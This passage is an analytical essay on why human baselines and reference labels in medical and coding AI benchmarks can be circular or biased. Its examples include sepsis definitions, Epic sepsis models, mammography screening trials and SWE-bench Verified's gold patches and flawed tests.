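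2. It rewrites each rule in a form that software can run, with the keywords and values that trigger the rule, the weeks of pregnancy in which it applies, and a branch for each possible situation.
3. A program searches the patients' histories for cases that trigger a rule, and an AI agent chooses the branch that fits each patient.
4. A model writes a question with four options. The branch determines the correct one, and no later step may change it.
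5. Another agent checks the evidence in the file and sets a cut-off date. The software hides everything after that date and deletes earlier notes that would give away the answer. If the file does not support the branch, the agent rejects the case.

The result is 1,500 questions with labels derived from rules. The hospital's doctors could in principle get these questions wrong, because the labels do not depend on what the doctors did.

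The written instructions do not, however, require the screening to keep only patients whose care followed the rules. Every rule must have a branch for something that staff did not find or did not do, so a patient who missed a recommended test can still enter the benchmark. This is an important difference from the driving-test sheets, which could never show a red light.

The screening favours patients who fit a branch neatly. It is more likely to exclude patients with two conditions that call for opposite treatments, and these are also the patients for whom a good doctor departs from a guideline. If someone later added the hospital's recorded decisions as a human arm, the doctors would probably appear to follow guidelines more closely than they do across all their patients. A count of the rejected cases, with reasons, would show how strong this effect is.

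Xiang and colleagues asked three resident physicians to check 100 of the questions. By majority vote, the residents judged 96 answers correct and one incorrect, and left three uncertain. This suggests that gross errors are rare, but the residents saw the official answer before they judged it, and it's easier to accept a reasonable answer than to arrive at it. If they had answered the questions first, the check would also have produced a live human arm.

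The scores are for 17 models, most of them small or built for speed. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 79.1% when given the relevant evidence and 68.7% when it had to find the evidence in the full history. These differences do not depend on how well the hospital's doctors followed the guidelines.

Marking criteria written by clinicians can still reflect guidelines rather than ordinary practice. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* examines 1,135 grading criteria that clinicians wrote. Of those about clinical facts or decisions, roughly 86% rest directly on a passage in a guideline or similar document. Clinicians follow guidelines much less often than that in practice, so these criteria may hold models to a standard that practising doctors do not meet.

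### Answers that begin with a specialist's advice

In an e-consult, a primary care doctor sends a written question to a specialist, who reads the patient's file and replies with advice. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 such cases, from a pool of 185, into tasks for AI agents. The agent works in a realistic copy of a hospital record system, where it has to find the relevant data, order tests or drugs, and write a plan.

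The reference answer starts from the specialist's reply. A language model helped draft the task, a model solution and the scoring checks. Eleven physicians then reviewed the drafts, an AI agent made the corrections they asked for, and the physicians approved or rejected each change. Liu and colleagues describe the physicians as "second-tier reviewers" whose job was to verify that the task reflected the specialist's original answer.

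The reviewers could correct faulty reasoning and flag dangers to the patient, so the answer key is better than a plain copy of the record. But eight of the eleven worked in internal or hospital medicine, while the tasks cover 21 specialties, so they may have been reluctant to overrule a specialist in another field.

GPT-5.5 was the best of 12 models and completed 46% of the tasks. To complete a task, an agent must pass every check, and there are 6.7 checks per task on average. The specialists who wrote the original replies would presumably score close to 100%, since the checks come from their advice. A second specialist might not. If that person met each check with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, they would complete about

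0.9^6.7 = 49%

of the tasks. That calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why 46% does not mean that the model is half as good as a doctor. Liu and colleagues found that the two strongest models rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often they left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning, and another specialist would probably leave out some of these too.

Other failures were serious regardless of how clinicians would have done on the same cases. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 mistook one form of adrenal insufficiency for another and recommended a drug that the patient did not need and that could have raised her blood pressure.

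### When a departure is justified

Guideline-based scoring can also be wrong, because a doctor may have a good reason for departing from a guideline and never record it. The patient may have refused the treatment or been too frail for it, but an evaluator who sees only the guideline and the action will count an error.

*Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma* shows how common such reasons can be. A tumour board is a meeting at which specialists agree on a plan for each cancer patient. Staff followed 86% of the board's recommendations and departed from 28. The researchers judged all 28 departures justified and plausible. In 21 of them the patient had decided against the recommendation, and the reasons for the rest included a change in the patient's condition and an insurer's refusal to pay. The researchers' judgement calls for some caution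 because the reasons presumably came from the staff who had departed from the recommendations, but a patient's refusal is not a medical error.

The reason for not following a recommendation is often missing from the record. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, a systematic review, found that staff carried out between 64% and 96% of recommendations. It cites evidence that 58.8% of unfollowed recommendations were linked to a lack of documentation. In such cases an evaluator can't tell whether staff had a good reason or made a mistake.

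Patients' outcomes can help a little in judging whether a doctor's departure from a guideline was reasonable. *Prospective multicenter evaluation of adherence to the Dutch guideline for children* followed children who came to hospital with an unexplained fever. Doctors often departed from the guideline, using fewer tests and other resources than it recommended, and the children did not fare worse. This suggests that many of the departures were reasonable, although the researchers say that not knowing the doctors' reasons is an important limitation. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* also cites a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues, which found that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when they treat their own families. Doctors presumably want good care for their relatives, so these departures may be reasonable too.

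These findings undermine the assumption that every departure is an error, but they do not show that the record is always right. The RealICU reviewers read the full files and could rate defensible choices "acceptable", and they still rated 114 actions potentially harmful.

### How often clinicians follow guidelines

Measured adherence in ordinary care is a useful check on any clinician arm that looks nearly perfect. In *Adherence to strong recommendations of the German Polytrauma Guideline*, Fetz, Bieler and colleagues (2026) analysed the treatment of 141,073 severely injured adults in German hospitals between 2011 and 2022. They examined eight strong recommendations, which are meant to apply to nearly every patient concerned, and found that doctors followed none of them all the time.

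| Recommended step | Patients who received it |
|---|---|
| Insert a breathing tube before hospital if the patient has almost stopped breathing | 92.0% |
| Check the position of the tube with a carbon dioxide monitor | 85.9% |
| Insert a breathing tube if the patient is unconscious | 85.5% |
| Scan the whole body by CT | 81.8% |
| Release trapped air that is compressing a lung | 81.3% |
| Give tranexamic acid, a clotting drug, for massive bleeding | 76.0% |
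| Open the chest of an unstable patient with a penetrating chest wound | 50.6% |
| Operate urgently on an injury that is pressing on the brain | 42.3% |

(The figures for trapped air and tranexamic acid include treatment in the hospital's trauma room. Before arrival, the rates were 27.2% and 32.3%.)

Some of these gaps are not failures of care. About 25,500 patients had no whole-body scan, but more than half of them died within an hour of arrival, had a penetrating wound or had only a head injury, which may all be valid reasons to skip it. Excluding these groups raises adherence from 81.8% to 89.2%. Some patients who had almost stopped breathing received a simpler airway device instead of a tube. Counting those devices, which the registry has recorded since 2015, brings adherence to 98.1%. The low figure for brain surgery is uncertain because Fetz and colleagues had to identify the patients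 from a general severity score.

The registry data did not identify patients or treatments well enough to test 71 of the guideline's 80 strong recommendations. An evaluator who built a clinician arm from this registry would find no violations of those 71, even if clinicians had violated them.

Other fields show similar variation. *Impact of the Japanese clinical practice guidelines for management of sepsis* examined 26 recommendations in a national hospital database. Adherence varied widely between recommendations and between hospitals, and publishing the guideline typically changed adherence by less than three percentage points.

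*Knowledge, practice patterns, and guideline implementation for pre-eclampsia risk management among obstetricians* covers a subject close to that of ObGynLongBench. It surveyed 307 obstetricians in China about preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. About 91% reported using the recommended range of aspirin doses, but only three reported following the advice to continue aspirin until delivery. A benchmark that used this advice as the correct answer would mark almost all of them wrong. The doctors' reports may not match what they do, but a departure by 99% of them looks more like disagreement with the advice, or a different local custom, than 304 separate mistakes.

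None of these rates applies directly to another hospital or another set of rules. But if a study reports that clinicians follow dozens of guideline rules 99% of the time, that result needs an explanation. The rules may be unusually easy to follow, as when a patient is barely breathing, or the evaluators may have filtered the cases or copied the answer key from the clinicians' recorded actions.

When the reasons for departures are unknown, evaluators can report a range of error rates. For whole-body scans, counting every missing scan as an error gives the German doctors an error rate of 18.2%. Excluding patients who may have had a valid reason to go without one gives 10.8% among the rest, and assuming a valid reason in every case gives zero. The same allowance must apply to the AI system. If an evaluator excuses a doctor who skips the scan for a patient with only a head injury, a model that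 does the same should not be marked wrong.

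## Diagnoses that depend on what clinicians ordered

A hospital database usually contains a diagnosis only if somebody looked for the disease, and clinicians look for diseases they already suspect. If they don't suspect a disease that a patient has, the patient enters the study as healthy and the records show no mistake. An answer key made of diagnoses therefore depends on clinicians' judgment, but this is harder to notice than when the key is made of their recorded actions, because a diagnosis looks like a fact about the patient's body.

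### How software decides who had sepsis

Sepsis has no accepted objective test, as *Application of the Sepsis-3 criteria to describe sepsis epidemiology* points out, so an international task force agreed on a set of criteria in 2016, known as Sepsis-3. Researchers who need to label thousands of hospital stays usually turn these criteria into two conditions that software can check:

- Organ dysfunction means a rise of at least two points in the patient's SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which adds up the scores of the six organ systems.
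- Suspected infection means that a clinician ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a sample of blood or another fluid in which the laboratory looks for microbes. If the culture came first, the antibiotics must follow within 72 hours. If the antibiotics came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours.

*The influence of gender on the epidemiology of and outcome from sepsis*, which labelled its patients this way, accurately calls the second condition "the clinician's recognition of suspected infection". If no clinician suspects an infection in a septic patient, that patient has no culture and no antibiotics, so the software labels them as free of sepsis.

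The first condition can depend on clinicians' orders too. In the same study, a missing measurement added nothing to the SOFA score. If nobody ordered a bilirubin test for a patient with a failing liver, the patient's liver counted as healthy.

Clinicians' false alarms can go unrecorded in a similar way. Suppose a drug is causing a patient's kidneys to fail, and a doctor who wrongly suspects an infection takes a culture and starts antibiotics. The patient now meets both conditions, so the software records sepsis and counts the doctor's suspicion as correct.

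### A model that finds more cases and scores lower

Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, all with clear organ dysfunction. Clinicians suspect an infection in 80 of them and order cultures and antibiotics. An AI model flags 90 of the 100, including 15 of the 20 the clinicians missed.

| | Clinicians | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients found, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
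| Labelled cases found, out of 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Measured sensitivity | 100% | 94% |
| Septic patients counted as false alarms | 0 | 15 |

The model is ten points better but appears six points worse. For each of the 15 patients whom only the model found, the evaluation records a false alarm instead of a correct detection.

The clinicians would score 100% however many patients they missed, because a missed patient is never labelled as a case. If they had suspected only 30 of the 100, only those 30 would have counted as cases, and the clinicians would have recognised all of them. This is an extreme form of incorporation bias, since the clinicians' suspicion is part of the standard they are scored against.

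The label also distorts comparisons between models. A model that flags exactly the 80 patients whom the clinicians suspected would score 100%. One that flags 70 of those 80 and all 20 of the others would score 88%, although it finds ten more septic patients. An evaluator using this score would pick the first model, which flags only patients the clinicians already suspected.

### A two-step test for circular labels

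Hagmann and Riezler proposed a statistical test for whether a model's inputs contain the measurements that produced its labels. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) calls these measurements "defining features" and applies the test to data from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany.

The test uses generalised additive models, a simple kind of statistical model that people can inspect. In its basic form, such a model predicts the label by adding up one curve per measurement:

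prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each curve shows how much a measurement contributes at each of its values. A flat curve at zero means that the measurement contributes nothing. For a numerical label such as a SOFA score, the fit of the whole model is

D² = 1 − Σ(label − prediction)² / Σ(label − average label)²

A fit of 0% is no better than always predicting the average, and 100% reproduces every label exactly. The test then has two steps:

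1. Choose some candidate measurements, for example those most strongly correlated with the label. Fit additive models to different combinations of them, and look for a fit close to 100%. If several combinations fit equally well, take the simplest model.
2. Add the remaining candidates to that model and look at their curves. If the curves are flat, although the same measurements contribute when the suspect feature is absent, then the suspect feature defines the label.

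The second step separates a defining feature from one that only predicts well. A good predictor still makes errors, which other measurements can help correct. But if bilirubin alone determines the label, the other measurements add nothing to a model that already includes bilirubin. Hagmann and colleagues sketch a proof that the curves for the other measurements flatten as the data grow, provided an additive model can approximate the labelling rule.

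| Label | Defining feature found | Fit without it | Fit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver SOFA score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney SOFA score | Creatinine and 24-hour urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

The liver result confirms that the test works, because the official liver score depends only on bilirubin, and the fitted curve had steps at the official thresholds. The kidney score is the higher of two scores, which a sum of curves cannot express exactly, but the test still identified the right two measurements.

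The sepsis result matters more for human baselines. Suspected infection reproduced the label almost perfectly and flattened every other curve, including the one for the SOFA score, nominally half of the definition. This happened because nearly everyone with a suspected infection also had organ dysfunction. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with suspected infection had a SOFA score below two, so 98% were labeled as sepsis. In this unit, the sepsis diagnosis was little more than a record of whether clinicians had ordered antibiotics and cultures.

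Hagmann and colleagues also removed a defining feature from the input to a neural network they had already trained. The network predicted liver scores from 43 measurements and was right 97% of the time on test data. When they replaced every bilirubin value with the average, the network predicted zero in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%. About that share of the test data had a score of zero, so the network was no more useful than a rule that always predicts zero.

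An outsider can run the test on a commercial model without seeing its training data by using the model's predictions in place of the labels. For the liver network, additive models reproduced its predictions with a fit of 99% when bilirubin was an input and 40% when it was not.

Partial circularity is harder to spot. Hagmann and Riezler studied a search tool for related patents, whose labels came from three kinds of link: citations by inventors, citations by patent examiners, and membership of the same patent family. A network that received all three as inputs had an F1 score of 100%. With only inventors' citations it scored 83%, and with none of the three it scored 75.9%. The 83% would probably not raise suspicion, but it was inflated because inventors' citations had also been used to define the labels.

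Hagmann and colleagues built the test for the inputs of machine-learning models and did not apply it to human results. An evaluator can extend it to human results by treating the clinicians' recorded decision as another candidate feature. If that decision alone reproduces the reference standard and flattens the curves of all the patient's measurements, the standard may be a copy of the decision. The Mannheim sepsis result is in effect an example, because "suspected infection" is something clinicians did.

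With a human arm, however, a near-perfect fit could also mean that the clinicians were excellent, since a doctor who is always right would match even an independent standard perfectly. The fit can be a reason to suspect circularity, but the evaluator has to find out where the labels came from to be sure.

The experiment with the missing bilirubin suggests a more direct check. The evaluator can delete the clinicians' orders from the records and compute the labels again. Under the usual Sepsis-3 rules, no patient would then be labeled as having sepsis. Deleting the treating doctors' decisions would not change diagnoses of broken wrists that a separate panel had made from X-rays of everyone who fell.

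### Sepsis alerts before clinicians act

Clinicians' orders can also improve an AI system's evaluation score. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a sepsis model whose predictors included antibiotics. Such a model can raise a patient's risk score after a doctor has begun treating the infection, when a correct alert is no longer useful.

Evaluators can remove this advantage by counting only the predictions made before clinicians acted. They usually measure the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 evaluation by Kamran and colleagues in which the first Epic model scored 0.62 overall but 0.47 before treatment,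 so its slight apparent skill came from patients whom clinicians were already treating.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They first counted all predictions made before a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Then they moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which is a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

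| Health system | AUROC before patients met Sepsis-3 | AUROC before clinicians' first order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The drops are small, so the criticism of the first version does not apply to the second. The new model can identify many patients before their doctors place an order.

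Moving the cut-off corrects the timing but does not change the labels. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not capture septic patients who never received cultures and antibiotics. When they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the labelled cases, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients had no sepsis label. Most of those alerts were probably wrong, but the data cannot show how many were for untreated septic patients. Senior physicians could review the files, as they did for RealICU, but they would have no culture results for patients whose cultures were never taken.

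One exclusion works in the model's favour. The study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable in those circumstances. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases, presumably including many that clinicians recognised almost at once. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

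### When the definition changes

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3; a version of SEP-1, the US standard for reporting hospital quality; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for tracking sepsis across the population.

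| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Among the same patients, the number counted as septic more than doubles from one definition to another. The model also looks considerably better under SEP-1 than under the Adult Sepsis Event, so a single AUROC means little unless the evaluator states the sepsis definition.

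Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis using only predictions made before clinicians acted. For Sepsis-3, they cut off predictions at the first order for a culture or antibiotics, and the AUROC did not fall. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had already set time zero for Sepsis-3 at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic. Moving the cut-off to the order could remove only very few predictions for septic patients.

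Stopping the analysis at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC substantially, to 0.75. This is hard to square with the paper's conclusion that performance did not degrade before clinicians recognised sepsis. But the fall may be partly an artefact of which patients remained in the analysis. A separate measure of the model's precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that a larger share of the remaining patients had sepsis. If most of them were sick enough to need a lactate test, it would have been harder to distinguish those with sepsis from those without. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the same cut-off lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02.

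The way evaluators select predictions can matter more than either cut-off. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays, without training it on local patients. They calculated the AUROC in two ways:

- One score per patient: for septic patients, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86.
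- Scores at regular times: every hour, they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62.

Scoring each patient once requires knowing when sepsis will begin, which no doctor knows at the time. It also discards false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay. Patients without sepsis had fewer chances to set off a false alarm because their stays were shorter, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for septic patients. At the same alert threshold, scoring each patient once produced about six false alerts for every correct one, while hourly checks produced 24.

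Other hospitals had better results from repeated predictions. Using a locally trained model, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Therefore, 0.62 is not a general estimate for the second version, but the gap between 0.86 and 0.62 shows how much a score can rise when evaluators select predictions by outcome.

### Alerts that change the diagnosis

An alert can cause the label that is later used to score it. Suppose a model flags a patient whose organs are failing for some reason other than infection. If the doctor orders a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, the patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria and the alert counts as correct, whereas it counts as false if the doctor ignores it.

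In the study by Wong and colleagues, clinicians saw the alerts, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They were somewhat reassured that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived. However, the hospitals were already using the first version's alerts, so the comparison shows only that the rate stayed about the same when one alert replaced another. Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing clinicians its scores.

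The same feedback can make an alert appear to save lives. Dutta and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts from the Epic model were introduced. Cull and colleagues identified septic patients from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then record another 50 patients with mild sepsis, and one of them dies, the rate falls to 14% without any improvement in treatment. Counting deaths among all patients, with or without a sepsis label, would avoid this error.

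### Breast cancers that only the AI would have flagged

Breast screening has a milder form of the same dependence. Radiologists read a woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests, which may include a biopsy. In a retrospective study, researchers run an AI system on old mammograms and compare its decisions with the cancers on record. If the AI system flags a woman whom the radiologists did not recall, any cancer she had may be missing from the record because she had no biopsy at the time. The AI system's correct decision then counts as a false alarm. This verification bias favours the radiologists.

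The bias is only partial because many missed cancers are found later, since a growing tumour will often cause symptoms. Researchers usually address the bias by following the women for some time and counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. A patient with unrecognised sepsis, by contrast, may recover or die without ever being diagnosed.

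*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this follow-up matters. The researchers ran a commercial AI system on 249,402 screenings from southern Denmark. Two radiologists had read each mammogram independently, and a third had settled any disagreement. They counted cancers for up to two years and compared the AI system with the first of the two radiologists.

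| Cancers | First reader found | AI system found |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed after a recall from screening (1,475) | 1,252 (84.9%) | 1,166 (79.1%) |
| Interval cancers (558) | 39 (7.0%) | 126 (22.6%) |
| All cancers (2,033) | 1,291 (63.5%) | 1,292 (63.6%) |

The last row shows a tie because the researchers set the AI system's threshold to match the first reader's overall sensitivity. At that threshold, the system correctly cleared 97.5% of the screenings without cancer, compared with 97.7% for the first reader.

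The other two rows are biased in opposite directions. A cancer could count as "diagnosed after a recall" only if the radiologists recalled the woman, a decision that the first reader influenced and the AI system did not. The interval cancers are mostly those that the radiologists' combined reading did not detect, so the first reader was bound to do badly on them. An evaluator who used only the cancers found after a recall would conclude that the AI system was almost six points worse than the first reader, while one who used only the interval cancers would conclude that it was three times as good.

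Even the total leaves out cancers that appeared after the two years. The AI system flagged roughly 6,100 screenings with no cancer on record. If 1% of these women had a cancer that was found only later, and the first reader had flagged none of those cancers, the AI system's sensitivity would be 64.6% and the first reader's 61.7%. The 1% is invented, but a small number of hidden cancers would be enough to break the tie.

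Longer follow-up can narrow this uncertainty, and it does not always favour the AI system. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had both ranked among the most suspicious 5%. They selected those from women whom both radiologists had passed and who had no cancer diagnosis during up to six years of follow-up. In a sample of 120 of these mammograms, about 70% of the AI markings were on calcifications alone (small deposits that are often harmless). The most common feature in a comparison group with cancer was a spiculated mass (a lump with spiky edges), and none of the markings was on one, so these alerts do seem to have been false alarms.

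The reviewers knew that the women had remained free of cancer, which probably made the markings easier to dismiss. The selection also means that the study cannot show what share of all AI-only alerts were false. Some of them were clearly right: in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, about 45% of interval cancers had received the AI model's highest score at the earlier screening. (A top score does not necessarily mean that the woman would have been recalled.)

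Follow-up can also be too long. A cancer diagnosed five years after a mammogram may not have existed at the time of the scan, in which case neither the radiologists nor the AI system missed it.

Another approach is to investigate the AI system's alerts when they occur. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which an AI system read each mammogram alongside two radiologists who did not know its results. Mammograms that the AI system scored above a threshold went to a conference of radiologists, even if neither radiologist had selected them. An alert from the AI system alone could therefore lead to a recall and a diagnosis, although the conference could dismiss it.

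### What randomisation changes

A randomised trial can compare two screening methods without using either one's decisions to judge the other. It randomly assigns women to two large groups, so both should start with about the same number of cancers. Each group has its own screening, recalls and biopsies. If one method misses more cancers, more should turn up in that group before the next screening.

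*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of such a trial, MASAI, which included about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, all participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025. The table also includes the trial's rate of cancers found at screening, from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

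| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support (82 cases against 93), but this difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial achieved its main aim, which was to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%.

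The interval cancer rate is the more reliable of the two main results, because sensitivity still depends a little on what each group's radiologists found. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening detected, which was 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 out of 6.76 with standard reading. Since the groups should have had similar numbers of cancers, some women in the standard group probably had cancers that were still undiagnosed after two years. If that group also had 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, standard reading detected only 63% of them.

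The error could also be in the opposite direction, because some of the extra cancers found with AI support might never have caused harm. Finding them would raise sensitivity without helping the women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes this as less likely, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. The interval cancer rate avoids this problem, since it counts only cancers that doctors diagnosed after screening had missed them.

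The trial compares two ways of working, with radiologists making the recall decisions in both groups, so it cannot show whether the AI system alone would do better than radiologists. But the radiologists in the standard group could miss cancers, and the 93 interval cancers in that group measure how often they did.

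## Merged code as the human standard

Unlike the Swedish screening trial, SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of AI programmers, has no count of human failures. It consists of 500 repair jobs from real software projects, and the human solution to each one passes. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's public leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), with 97%. The 100% for human solutions does not come from programmers who took the test, so the three-point gap does not measure how far the model is from a human programmer.

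The benchmark measures skill, but it has also served as a safety evaluation. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists it among the evaluations the company used to track the risk from models that act autonomously.

### Where the tasks and tests came from

In an open-source project, anyone can report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an issue. A programmer with a solution proposes a change to the code, called a patch, by submitting a pull request. The project's maintainers review it, often ask for revisions, and merge it if they are satisfied. Many pull requests also add automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the results.

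Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this history into a benchmark. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python and selected tasks in three steps:

1. They kept pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. This left 11,407.
2. They separated the tests in each pull request from the rest of the change, which they call the gold patch.
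3. They ran the tests on the old code, first without the gold patch and then with it. They kept a task only if everything ran and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

A model receives the issue and the old code but not the tests. To solve the task, its patch must pass every test that failed before the gold patch and passed after it, plus every test that passed both before and after.

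The human score is therefore 100% by construction. The third step excludes any gold patch that fixed nothing its own tests could detect, and the list of required tests contains only tests that the gold patch passes. If a programmer's fix made a new test pass but broke an older one in the same file, Jimenez and colleagues would leave the broken test out of the scoring, and the programmer would still get full marks.

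The first step, outcome filtering, removes every pull request that maintainers did not merge. Some human work does fail at this stage. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined 199,343 human pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks, and found that maintainers merged 78.9% of them. The other 42,000 or so were not all bad, because programmers also abandon pull requests or duplicate each other's work, but SWE-bench would have excluded them all.

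The selection makes sense as a check on the tasks. If the only known solution fails the tests, something is wrong with the task or the computer it runs on, and nobody should grade a model on that task. Epoch AI's public *SWE-bench Verified* results also use only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own machines. The gold patch is a misleading human baseline only when readers take its 100% score as the level of a human programmer.

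Published comparisons with people do not all use the same human baseline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots the best models' results as a percentage of a human baseline and puts them close to 100% in 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the best raw score as 80.9% in February 2026. The chart's human baseline therefore seems to be well below 100%. A model that is level with people on that baseline could be almost 20 points behind them if the baseline were 100%.

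### Tests written for one patch

Programmers usually write tests to check their own fix. Those tests may depend on how they named their functions or worded their error messages, so someone who solves the same problem differently can fail them.

OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 to remove such tasks. It hired 93 experienced developers to check 1,699 of the original tasks, assigned three to each, and dropped a task if any of them saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail a valid solution. One of these tasks came from a user's report that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The tests required a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers and the programmer had settled on while discussing the pull request, so a model or another programmer would have had to guess it.

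OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for problems that included vague descriptions, and chose the 500 from the rest. It still expected a typical software engineer to solve fewer than 100% of those 500.

The screening missed a good deal. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI took 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

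| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the original solution that the description does not mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

An example of the first flaw comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue was a request for diagrams that show type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The original programmer wrote a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by name. A patch that draws the right diagrams but has no function by that name fails before the tests check any diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tests that call functions introduced by the gold patch, but they missed this one.

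If the maintainers had instead merged a second programmer's equally good patch for the pylint issue, with a function called "read_annotation" and tests that import it, the benchmark would contain that patch. The patch that now scores 100% would fail those tests and score zero.

The second flaw can come from giving a model less information than the human had. In a task from sympy, a mathematics program, the original programmer fixed three related issues in one pull request. The model is given a description of only one, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

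The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI did not audit, may contain more. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. One of their reasons was that maintainers had merged every solution. But maintainers merge a pull request when it suits the project, and they have little reason to care whether its tests would also pass someone else's solution.

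### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

OpenAI said it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of flawed tests and because models had seen the answers. The benchmark's projects are public, so their code and its later corrections end up in training data. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to such a parameter in a later version of Django.

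In the latest results, Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed, the model passed at least 67 tasks that the reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Some of the flaws may have been less serious than the reviewers thought. The model may also have remembered the gold patches, or become good at guessing what the original programmer would have done. If it did either, its score partly measures how closely it matches one particular human solution.

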